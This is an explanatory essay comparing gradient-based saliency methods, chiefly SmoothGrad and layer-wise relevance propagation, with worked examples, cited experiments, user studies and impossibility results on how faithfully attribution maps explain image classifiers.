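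These settings don't suit every dataset. Smilkov and colleagues noted that the best noise level depends on the image. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) used far more noise for handwritten digits than for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. On CIFAR-10, no noise level produced a sharp map with either of the two networks tested.

Smilkov and colleagues' evidence for SmoothGrad was visual. They used Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet photographs, and a small CNN trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. On a random sample of 200 photographs, they judged the SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, gave the sharpest maps but often failed on images with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most.

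SmoothGrad's developers also looked at pictures containing two objects, such as a cat and a dog. For each picture they computed one map per class, rescaled both to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted one from the other. SmoothGrad appeared to separate the two objects better than the other methods did. This check is useful because a method that only outlined everything in the picture would fail it, but it again relied on the developers judging a few examples by eye.

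Display choices also affect how the maps look. The SmoothGrad paper caps the highest values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels could otherwise leave the rest of the map black. For photographs it shows absolute values, on the grounds that the sign of a derivative depends on context. For example, brightening a ball might raise the score on a dark background and lower it on a bright one. The paper also raises a concern about multiplying the map by the image. This makes maps look sharper, but an edge in the photograph can then appear in the result even if the gradient map has no edge there.

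Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the improvement might have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. They also found that training a network on noisy images made its gradient maps cleaner, and that combining this training with SmoothGrad gave the most coherent maps. But training on noisy images requires a new network, so it can't help explain an existing one.

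### What the average estimates

The algorithm has a more precise justification than its visual results. Define a smoothed classifier whose score for an image is the average of the original score over all possible noisy copies:

S_σ(x) = E[S(x + ε)]

Here E denotes the average over the noise. The derivative of an average equals the average of the derivatives, so the gradient of the smoothed classifier is

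∇S_σ(x) = E[∇S(x + ε)]

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side from n samples. Zhou, Ma and colleagues prove in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) that such an estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average for any n, and that it converges to the true value as n grows. More copies reduce the sampling error, but only σ determines what the map converges to.

A single ReLU neuron with a weight of 1 and no bias shows the effect. Its gradient is 0 for a negative input and 1 for a positive one. Suppose the input is 0.1 and σ is 0.2. A noisy copy has a gradient of 1 if the noise is above −0.1, which is half a standard deviation below zero. The probability of this is 0.69, so the smoothed gradient is 0.69.

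| Input | Gradient | Smoothed gradient, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| −0.01 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.99 |

The plain gradient jumps from 0 to 1 between −0.01 and 0.01, while the smoothed gradient rises by only 0.04. A deep network has many such jumps, and averaging over noisy copies softens all of them.

With a finite number of copies, the result varies from run to run. Each copy in the example has a gradient of either 0 or 1, so the standard deviation of one copy's gradient is √(0.69 × 0.31) = 0.46. With 50 copies, the standard error is 0.46/√50 = 0.065, or about 9% of the average of 0.69. Reducing this error to a tenth would take 5,000 copies, a hundred times as many. A map may therefore look stable at 50 copies while its individual values are still fairly imprecise.

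Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that the fully averaged map changes by at most G/(2σ) times the distance the image moves. Here G is the greatest length of the classifier's gradient anywhere. For the ReLU neuron with σ = 0.2, the limit on the map's slope is 2.5, and the actual maximum is about 2. Doubling σ halves the limit. The limit doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but G can be very large in a deep network, so the guarantee may be weak in practice.

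### Signs, squares and variance

The derivation requires the gradients to keep their signs until after averaging. Taking absolute values afterwards for display is harmless, but taking them before averaging gives a result that no longer estimates the gradient of the smoothed classifier. Suppose a pixel's derivative is 3 in half of the noisy copies and −3 in the other half. The signed average is 0 because the fluctuations cancel, as Smilkov and colleagues intended. If we take absolute values first, the average is 3, and the pixel looks important because its derivative fluctuates.

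Two variants of SmoothGrad discard the sign deliberately. If gₖ is a pixel's derivative in copy k and ḡ is the average over the copies, they are:

- Squared SmoothGrad = (1/n) Σₖ gₖ²
- VarGrad = (1/n) Σₖ (gₖ − ḡ)²

VarGrad is the variance of the derivative over the noisy copies. Squared SmoothGrad is the average of the squared derivative, which equals the square of the average derivative, ḡ², plus VarGrad.

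| Derivative in the noisy copies | SmoothGrad | Absolute values first | Squared SmoothGrad | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Half 3, half −3 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

SmoothGrad ranks the first pixel higher, and the other three measures rank the second higher. VarGrad gives the first pixel a value of zero. In a linear classifier, every derivative is constant, so VarGrad's map would be blank even though every pixel with a non-zero weight affects the score.

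A pixel whose derivative changes a lot may still matter, because the classifier's response to it depends strongly on the rest of the image. Squared SmoothGrad has also done better than the signed version in experiments that retrain a classifier after removing the highlighted pixels. But the smoothed-classifier argument doesn't apply to either variant, and both retain the fluctuation that SmoothGrad was meant to average away. A result for one version of SmoothGrad is therefore weak evidence about the others.

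### Saturation remains

*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes SmoothGrad as a response to two problems, fluctuating gradients and saturation. Smilkov and colleagues claimed to address only the first. They described saturation as a separate issue and named LRP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues) as attempts to address it.

A function with one input shows why averaging over noise doesn't solve the second problem:

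f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises with x until both equal 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output would fall from 1 to 0 if x were absent. With σ = 0.2, a noisy copy has a non-zero gradient only if the noise is below −1, which is five standard deviations from zero. This happens in about three of every ten million copies, so SmoothGrad also gives a score of almost 0.

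More noise helps only a little. At σ = 1, the smoothed gradient is 0.16, but noise of this size is half as large as the input. Smoothing does help near the bend: at x = 1.1, the plain gradient is still 0, while SmoothGrad with σ = 0.2 gives 0.31. SmoothGrad can therefore detect a feature that has only just saturated, but not one well past that point.

Integrated Gradients handles the example because it averages the gradient along the path from the baseline, not around the image. From a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path to x = 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. This equals f(2) − f(0), because the scores from Integrated Gradients always add up to the difference between the outputs at the image and at the baseline, a property Sarpong and Commey call completeness.

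With a baseline of 1.5, however, the output is flat along the whole path, so Integrated Gradients gives 0. Averaging along a single line can also leave some speckle, because the line may pass through regions where the gradients are shattered. Smilkov and colleagues therefore also averaged Integrated Gradients maps over noisy copies, and found that the results looked more coherent.

LRP also fails on this network. At x = 2, the hidden neuron ReLU(1 − x) outputs 0, so the entire score of 1 comes from the output bias and LRP-0 gives the input no relevance. This result depends partly on how the network computes the function. A network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) gives the same output for inputs of zero or more. LRP-0 still assigns the input 0, because the input's positive and negative relevance cancel, but the z-plus rule assigns it 1.

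| Method at x = 2 | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from 0 | 1 | 1 |
| LRP-0 | 0 | 0 |
| LRP, z-plus rule | 0 | 1 |

Smilkov and colleagues were right that LRP attempts to deal with saturation, but its success depends on the propagation rule and how the network is built. SmoothGrad has the advantage of depending only on the function the network computes, so two networks that always give the same output get the same map. Here, though, the map consistently misses the contribution of x. A blank region in a SmoothGrad map therefore doesn't show that the classifier would give the same score without that region.

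### The wrong function?

Hospitals and companies use the original classifier, not its smoothed version. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that smoothing therefore makes a map easier to read at the cost of faithfulness. They define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the gradients of the two functions, added up over the data:

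gap = ∫ ‖∇S(x) − ∇S_σ(x)‖² dx

For the ReLU neuron at an input of 0.1, the squared distance is (1 − 0.69)², or about 0.1. The squared distance is the same at −0.1, where SmoothGrad gives the input a score of 0.31 even though the neuron is off and a tiny change to the input can't affect the output.

Mehrpanah and colleagues also question whether the speckle is noise. They argue that, for images, speckle in a gradient map reflects sharp changes in the network's output. To test this, they trained otherwise identical networks with a smoothed replacement for the ReLU, and varied how smooth it was. The smoother the replacement, the less speckle the plain gradient maps had. This is good evidence that the speckle comes from the network's structure, but it doesn't show that the speckle identifies the pixels that decided a classification, because a function can have many small kinks that hardly affect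 its output.

The explanation gap is hard to measure because most attribution methods don't give access to the function they implicitly explain. Mehrpanah and colleagues measured the average spatial frequency of each map, which is higher when the map has finer grain. They used the difference between this frequency and the plain gradient's as a stand-in for the gap, and averaged the results over 1,000 images. The CNN in the table was trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and the two larger networks on ImageNet.

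| | CNN with ReLU | CNN with smoothed ReLU | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the plain gradient | 0.390 | 0.202 | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| Change under SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Change under Integrated Gradients | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Change under LRP | 0.005 | undefined | 0.019 | undefined |

SmoothGrad changed the frequency by 27% on the first CNN, more than any other method tested. On ResNet-50, a much deeper and more widely used CNN, SmoothGrad made a change of only 6%, slightly less than LRP did. The size of the problem therefore varies greatly between networks.

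The stand-in is also crude, because two maps can have the same grain and highlight entirely different parts of an image. LRP's small change on the first CNN therefore doesn't mean that its map matched the gradient. The definition itself gives the plain gradient a gap of zero, which is right only if the gradient is the faithful explanation. At x = 2 in the saturation example, the plain gradient would get a perfect score even though it shows the input as having no effect.

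A theorem by Agarwal and colleagues supplies a reply to the charge that SmoothGrad explains the wrong function. They compare it with LIME, a method that changes an input in many ways, records the classifier's outputs, and fits a simple model to them. Their variant, C-LIME, adds Gaussian noise to the input and fits a linear model by least squares, without LIME's distance weights or its penalty on complicated explanations. They prove that SmoothGrad and C-LIME converge to the same scores. The score of pixel i is

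cov(S(a), aᵢ) / σ²

where a is a noisy copy, aᵢ is the value of pixel i in that copy, and cov is the covariance. A pixel gets a high score if the class score tends to be higher in the copies where that pixel is brighter.

This formula contains only outputs of the original classifier. In the ReLU example, 0.69 is the slope of the straight line that best fits the neuron's real outputs for inputs scattered around 0.1. The score of 0.31 at −0.1 also makes sense, because the neuron responds to some of the nearby inputs. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient both describe how the same classifier's score varies with the pixels, SmoothGrad for changes of about σ and the plain gradient for very small changes.

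Agarwal and colleagues bound the number of copies each method needs to converge. The bound for SmoothGrad grows with the logarithm of the number of input values, while the bound for C-LIME grows slightly faster than the number of input values. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, whose logarithm is about 12. SmoothGrad also converged faster in their experiments, which used synthetic data and tables from areas such as finance and online shopping. So anyone who can compute gradients has good reason to use SmoothGrad for this linear fit.

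I think this answers the objection that SmoothGrad explains a different classifier, but two problems remain. A straight line can be a poor summary of the outputs, and the map doesn't show how well the line fits. The noisy copies may also be unlike any image the classifier was trained on, in which case the map describes the classifier's behaviour on images it will never receive. The map's meaning depends on the noise level, so people who publish a SmoothGrad map should always report that level. *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024) studies the choice of noise level for networks trained on different samples of data. More smoothing makes the maps of these networks more alike, but takes each map further from the original gradient.

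### Keeping the noise within range

Adding noise can push pixel values outside the valid range, making a nearly black pixel darker than black or a nearly white one brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) attributes some of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range values. An earlier version of this work, *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024), measured how often they occur by applying SmoothGrad to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 50 copies of each and a σ of 20% of the range. Every photograph produced out-of-range copies, and on average 12.6% of the pixel values fell outside the range.

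AdaptGrad gives every pixel its own σ, which depends on how close the pixel is to the end of the range:

σᵢ = (distance from xᵢ to the nearer end of the range) / 2.24

The 2.24 corresponds to the recommended confidence level of 95%. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 gets a σ of 0.22, close to SmoothGrad's usual value, while a dark pixel of 0.1 gets 0.045.

If the input of the ReLU neuron is a pixel on this scale, SmoothGrad with σ = 0.2 makes it negative in 31% of the copies. The neuron switches off only in those copies, which reduces the score from 1 to 0.69. The gradient is 1 for every possible pixel value above zero. AdaptGrad gives a score of 0.99, which describes the neuron much better over the range of inputs it can receive.

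However, the adjustment smooths the map unevenly, because it adds no noise to pixels that are completely black or white. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that AdaptGrad may also keep more of the original gradient's noise, because it limits the spread of the added noise in both directions according to the end of the range nearer to the pixel's value.

They compared the methods mainly by eye and by sparseness, which measures how strongly a map concentrates on a few pixels, and counted higher sparseness as better.

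| Sparseness | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.542 | 0.555 | 0.563 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.533 | 0.542 | 0.554 |
| AdaptGrad | 0.561 | 0.562 | 0.566 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.552 | 0.557 | 0.563 |

AdaptGrad has the highest sparseness on all three networks, but only by small margins. The plain gradient also scores higher than SmoothGrad on all three, so if sparseness measured map quality, SmoothGrad would make maps worse. Zhou and colleagues concede that such measures assess an explanation only indirectly. Their count of out-of-range pixels is convincing evidence of a defect in SmoothGrad, but the evidence that AdaptGrad's maps are more faithful is much weaker.

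NoiseGrad, the last method in the table, adds noise to the network instead of the image. It multiplies the weights by random factors centred on 1, computes the gradient, and averages the gradients from many such networks. FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the image, so with 10 altered networks and 50 noisy images it needs 500 gradients. NoiseGrad avoids impossible images, but its map averages over networks that nobody uses, and Agarwal and colleagues' reply doesn't address this problem.

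### Replacing the sampling

SmoothGrad needs n backward passes for one map, and its error falls only in proportion to 1/√n. Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, point out that people therefore use few samples and accept an imprecise average. Their method, SmoothDiff, uses the expected derivatives of the network's parts, so it doesn't have to sample the whole network's gradient repeatedly.

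A network's gradient is a product of Jacobians, one for each layer. Each Jacobian is the table of derivatives of a layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. In a linear or convolutional layer, these derivatives are the weights, which don't change when noise is added to the image. Only the derivatives of the nonlinear parts vary, and SmoothDiff targets those. For the ReLU neuron in the first example, the expected derivative is the probability that the neuron is on. With Gaussian noise, a formula gives this probability as 0.69, so there is no standard error.

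SmoothGrad multiplies the layers' Jacobians for each noisy copy and then averages the products, whereas a layer-by-layer method averages each layer's Jacobian first and then multiplies the averages. The two results are equal if the layers vary independently, but the same noise passes through all of them. A layer-by-layer method will therefore generally only approximate SmoothGrad, and how closely it does so has to be tested on each kind of network.

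Hill and colleagues report a speedup of more than two orders of magnitude and strong results on several benchmarks. Since a map still requires at least one backward pass, the comparison is presumably with SmoothGrad at far more than the usual 50 samples. The speedup would then matter most to people who want a precise average. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) takes a related approach, avoiding repeated noisy evaluations by using a formula to soften the on-off decisions inside the network. It also combines this softening with SmoothGrad, treating the two as complementary.

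These methods narrow the difference between SmoothGrad and LRP. SmoothGrad was originally appealing because it needed only ordinary gradients, while SmoothDiff, like LRP, works inside the network. But SmoothDiff is still meant to estimate a quantity defined by the classifier's outputs and the noise, whereas an LRP map depends on the rules chosen for each layer.

### Averaging LRP maps

Averaging over noisy copies works with any attribution method. In *SmoothLRP*, Raulf, Däubener and colleagues (2021) averaged the LRP maps of 50 noisy copies, using a σ of 0.05. They used VGG-16 and compared the results for LRP-0, the epsilon and gamma rules, and a composite. On a photograph of a castle, every version improved slightly, with less noise below the castle. The change was most visible for LRP-0, as one would expect, since LRP-0 equals gradient times input in a ReLU network.

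They then compared the composite with its averaged version on 300 ImageNet photographs. Averaging reduced the background noise in almost all of them, but the six people surveyed didn't always prefer the averaged maps. They tended to choose the original LRP map when it showed many details and edges, which averaging often weakens. Six people's preferences are at most evidence about plausibility, but the result suggests that a good composite already does much of the smoothing, so adding noise helps it less.

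Raulf and colleagues also used the variation between noisy copies to detect adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. The LRP maps of these images varied more from copy to copy than those of ordinary images, and a threshold on this variance identified 138 of 253 adversarial examples. Turning the pixels with the most variable relevance white, 1,000 at a time, restored the correct label for 44 of the 138. Raulf and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the detection rate is hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms on ordinary images.

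How many copies an average needs depends on how widely the individual maps can vary. Binder and colleagues analyse this with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities. If a pixel's score always lies within a range of width r, the average over m copies is within t of its true value with a probability of at least 1 − δ, provided that

m ≥ r² ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

For the gradient, the bound on r grows with the product of the sizes of the weights in all the layers, so networks with large weights may need many more copies. For the alpha-beta rule, the bound doesn't depend on the sizes of the weights, because multiplying all of a neuron's weights by ten leaves the fractions unchanged. Under z-plus, r is 1 if the total relevance is set to 1.

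The bound is too loose to determine how many copies to use. It would require about 18,400 copies for z-plus to keep the error within 1% of the total relevance with 95% confidence, and 1% is hundreds of times the average pixel's share in a 224 by 224 image. If β is above zero, r also grows exponentially with depth. For α = 2 and β = 1 in a network with 16 layers, r is about 3 billion.

Binder and colleagues therefore also measured convergence directly. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they computed two separate averages and calculated the distance between them. The table shows how many times larger the typical distance was for gradients than for LRP, with 50 copies and Gaussian noise. The gradient method was squared SmoothGrad, not the signed average.

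| Network | Raw maps, z-plus | Raw maps, α = 2 | Rescaled maps, z-plus | Rescaled maps, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 546 | 85 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 2,860 | 875 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny (a vision transformer) | 17,325 | 2,361 | 4.1 | 1.8 |

The very large ratios for the raw maps mostly reflect the different scales of the scores. People look at the pattern of a heatmap, which doesn't change if every score is multiplied by the same number, so the rescaled maps give the fairer comparison. On those, z-plus still has a clear advantage. The α = 2 rule has only a modest advantage, and none with 25 copies on ResNet-50.

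An LRP average under z-plus therefore settles faster than squared SmoothGrad, but a map that settles quickly may not be faithful. Binder and colleagues say the same independence from the size of the weights explains why LRP maps change so little when researchers replace a network's trained weights with random ones.

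## The case against relying on either

People often consult an attribution map to learn what the classifier would do with a different image. A doctor who sees a bright patch on the hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray wants to know whether the classifier's diagnosis would change without the label. Sceptics argue that one score per pixel may not contain the answer, whichever method computes the scores. They also point to experiments in which maps gave people little help in judging a classifier.

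### One score, many behaviours

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a formal version of the first objection for attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its pixel scores add up to the difference between the class scores for the image and the baseline. It is linear if, when a network computes a separate function of each pixel and adds the results, each pixel gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole network.

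Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP is a family of methods that estimate Shapley values, usually with a set of training examples as the baseline.

A network with a single pixel is enough to show the problem. Suppose the pixel has a value of 0.5, the baseline is black (0), and someone wants to know whether brightening the pixel to 0.6 would raise the class score. Here are three possible networks:

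- A = 2.25x − 1.25 ReLU(x − 0.4)
- B = 2.75x − 3.75 ReLU(x − 0.4)
- C = 2.5x − 2.5 ReLU(x − 0.4)

All three output 0 for black and 1 for the image. No other pixel can share the total, so completeness requires the pixel's score to be 1 in every case. But brightening the pixel to 0.6 raises A's output to 1.1, lowers B's to 0.9, and leaves C's at 1.

The general proof follows the same steps. It starts with any behaviour for the network near the image, then adds a bend further away so that the output at the baseline gives the pixel a chosen score. Linearity extends the argument to images with many pixels, because it stops the method from moving part of the score to pixels that the network ignores. The same construction can give a pixel a negative score even though brightening it raises the output. For example, a network that matches A between 0.4 and 0.6 but outputs 2 for black would give the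 pixel a score of −1.

Therefore, no rule for reading such a map can guarantee better results than guessing. If a rule detects every network that behaves like B at least 90% of the time, there is some network like A for which it raises a false alarm at least 90% of the time. The theorem requires the baseline to lie outside the range of changes in question and the class of networks to be flexible enough to contain these bends, as ordinary ReLU networks are.

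This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce such networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also analysed a family of very simple functions, axⁿ − x with a random a. For a complete and linear method, the score and the slope had different signs in a quarter to half of cases.

### Does the theorem cover LRP and SmoothGrad?

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't cover SmoothGrad, because SmoothGrad is not complete, meaning that its pixel values don't have to add up to the difference between the image's score and a baseline's. For the linear classifier S = 3x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, SmoothGrad gives the two pixels values of 3 and 1, which add up to 4, but the score for the image (0.1, 0.8) is only 1.1 higher than the score for a black image. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient can be used to tell whether a network is sensitive to a feature, provided that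 the change in the feature is small enough.

LRP's conservation looks more like completeness, but LRP divides up the class score itself without subtracting a baseline's score. LRP-0 also loses relevance to the biases. In a ReLU network without biases, LRP-0 is complete with respect to a black image, but then the theorem's other assumption fails, because doubling every pixel value doubles the output and so a function of one pixel can't change slope at 0.4. LRP isn't guaranteed to be linear either, since the z-plus rule can produce different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

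The theorem as stated therefore reaches neither method. The three small networks still cause trouble for some versions of both.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of brightening the pixel to 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LRP, z-plus rule | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LRP-0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.05 | 1.03 | −0.91 | 0.06 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

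Any version of LRP that passes the full class score to the pixels must give the single pixel a 1 in all three networks. LRP-0 gets the signs right because it follows the local gradient, although that gradient is unstable. SmoothGrad works when the noise is small, but at σ = 0.2 it gives B a positive score of 0.16, because 31% of the noisy copies fall below 0.4, where B rises steeply. This score correctly summarizes how B responds to changes of about 0.2 in both directions, but it is misleading for someone who wants to brighten the pixel by 0.1.

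Bilodeau and colleagues tested SmoothGrad, but not LRP, on trained networks. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and picked 20 test examples. They then raised or lowered one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution scores predicted the direction and size of the effect. On some tabular datasets, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did much better than chance. On the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, every method was close to chance.

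The test put SmoothGrad at a disadvantage. If the 0.1 in the noise description is a variance, as the notation suggests, σ was 0.32 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, three times the largest change tested. But the plain gradient, which uses no noise, also performed close to chance. The better defence is that people rarely use a heatmap to judge a single pixel. They use it to judge a region, such as the label on the X-ray, and this experiment didn't test regions.

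Another objection is that both methods can highlight pixels that are unrelated to the object being classified. Suppose pixel 1 records the object's brightness plus the room's lighting, and pixel 2 records only the lighting. A good classifier computes x₁ − x₂ to cancel out the lighting. Pixel 2 then has a weight of −1, and both LRP-0 and SmoothGrad generally give it a non-zero score, even though the lighting is unrelated to the object. Statisticians call pixel 2 a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists LRP and gradients among many methods that give importance to such variables. The map is still faithful, because the classifier does use pixel 2, but a reader could wrongly conclude that pixel 2 contains information about the object.

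### What people can do with the maps

The theorem concerns a user who has only the scores and knows nothing else about the network. People also know what dogs and X-rays look like, so they might learn more from a map than the theorem suggests. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this with 1,150 online participants in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's decisions, usually with attribution maps as well, and then predicted its decisions on seven new images without maps. One comparison group saw no maps, and another saw heatmaps of eye-catching regions that had nothing to do with the classifier.

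In the first of three tasks, a CNN had learned to tell huskies from wolves largely by the background. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that look alike to a layperson. The third used ResNet-50's decisions, half of them wrong, on kit foxes and red foxes. The table gives participants' accuracy relative to the group without maps, so 1 means the maps made no difference.

| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
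|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Unrelated heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

SmoothGrad helped significantly in the first two tasks, but no method helped in the fox task. By the last round of the husky task, participants who had seen SmoothGrad's maps predicted 78% of the decisions correctly, compared with 63% for those without maps. Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from a late convolutional layer, did even better on that task.

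Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which parts of an image affect the classifier's decision, but not which features of those parts matter. The location is enough if the classifier relies on snow, but not if it relies on the shape of the ears and the heatmap highlights the ears of both kinds of fox. Across the three tasks, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on only three pairs of classes.

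LRP was not among the six methods tested, but gradient times input, which is equivalent to LRP-0 in ReLU networks, gave no significant benefit in any task. This result counts against LRP-0 but provides little evidence about composite forms of LRP.

In the husky task, participants had to work out a rule from examples. Someone who checks a medical classifier faces a harder problem, because they don't know whether anything is wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted spurious cues in the training images. A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it, such as a hospital tag that appears only on X-rays of younger children. They confirmed that adding a cue to a new image changed the classifier's prediction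 to the associated class more than 85% of the time.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants knew that there might be a spurious cue. The explanations came from SmoothGrad or from two methods that don't produce heatmaps, and a control group saw only the classifier's predictions. They did not test LRP.

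Among participants who didn't know about the cue, the median rating of the flawed classifier was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad. Both groups gave the sound classifier a median rating of 4. SmoothGrad made people more doubtful of the flawed classifier, and the difference was statistically significant, but a 3 means they were undecided. With SmoothGrad, the median was still 3 among participants who knew about the possible cue. The only group to reject the flawed classifier, with a median of 2, knew about the cue and used TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names.

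Adebayo and colleagues also compared SmoothGrad maps of tagged hand X-rays with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.66 for classifiers that relied on the tag and 0.53 for those that didn't, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the classifier uses it. When the cue was a blurred background, the similarity was only 0.20 even for classifiers that relied on it.

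Heatmaps may contain signs of a spurious cue even when people can't see them. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, trained 100 networks with a spurious cue and 100 without, using images of simple artificial shapes. They then trained a second classifier to tell from a heatmap which kind of network had produced it. On networks it hadn't seen, it was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image, against 50% for guessing. But the second classifier needed many examples of networks with a known cue, and a hospital that has bought one network doesn't have those examples.

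Newer work has not settled whether to rely on either method. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked 65 people about maps made with plain gradients and Integrated Gradients from networks trained in different ways. The participants found the maps from one kind of training more sufficient and trustworthy. Their answers concern plausibility, and people can trust a map for bad reasons. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* cites studies in which people tended to believe an algorithm even when its explanations were wrong or random. It concludes that adopting SmoothGrad, LIME or SHAP may be worse than using no explanation, though it offers no new experiment to support this.

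### The photographer's tag

Supporters can answer with a case in which LRP maps exposed a cue that nobody had noticed. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied LRP to two classifiers that both recognised horses well in PASCAL VOC 2007. One was a neural network, and its maps highlighted the horse and rider. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises local image features. Its maps highlighted the lower left corner of some photographs, where a tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

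They then altered the images. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision for "horse" but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". This evidence would stand even if every theoretical objection to LRP were correct.

LRP was useful for choosing which alteration to try. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same kind of test, changing the image and running the network again, and show that enough runs will always give the right answer about a chosen set of pixels. But checking ten pixels can take about 20,000 runs, and the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A map that highlights one corner of the image makes the search manageable.

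The neural network had a flaw too, and it was harder to find with heatmaps. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the edges of the photographs. The network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by padding that continued a plain blue sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. They found it only with SpRAy, a procedure that groups similar heatmaps across a whole dataset. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

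These successes show that LRP can lead people to correct hypotheses, including some that nobody had in mind. They don't show how often it misses a cue or raises a false alarm, because we hear about the discoveries and not about the searches that found nothing. The experts who found the tag also had two classifiers to compare and a cue that was easy to see, while most participants in the user studies had neither.

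Even so, using a map to approve a classifier requires stronger evidence than using it to choose the next experiment. If a hospital approves a classifier because its maps look sensible, a missed cue can harm patients. When a map wrongly suggests that a classifier relies on a tag, someone wastes an afternoon cutting tags out of photographs. The user studies and the padding case are therefore strong reasons not to use either method for approval, but much weaker reasons not to use the maps to choose experiments.

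### Networks that come with their explanation

Some sceptics would rather change the network than improve the map. B-cos networks are one design of this kind. A B-cos neuron uses weights of length 1 and multiplies the usual weighted sum, w·x, by a measure of how well the input matches the weights:

output = |cos θ|^(B−1) × (w·x)

Here θ is the angle between the input and the weights, and B is a number above 1 that the designer chooses. A poor match between input and weights shrinks the output, so training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns they detect. If the network has no biases or nonlinear parts that break this form, its computation for one image reduces to a weighted sum of the pixels. The terms of that sum are the explanation. They add up exactly to the class score, and computing them doesn't require choosing a propagation rule or a noise level.

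Even an exact account of how a network computed its output for one image doesn't predict its output for an altered image. For example, a single B-cos neuron with B = 2 and weights (0.28, 0.96) outputs 0.64 for the image (0.8, 0.6), with the first pixel contributing 0.18 and the second 0.46. Raising the first pixel to 1 lowers the output to 0.63, despite that pixel's positive contribution, because the image now matches the weights less well. The B-cos design removes the doubt about whether the map describes the network's computation, but finding the effect of a change to the image still requires making that change and running the network again.

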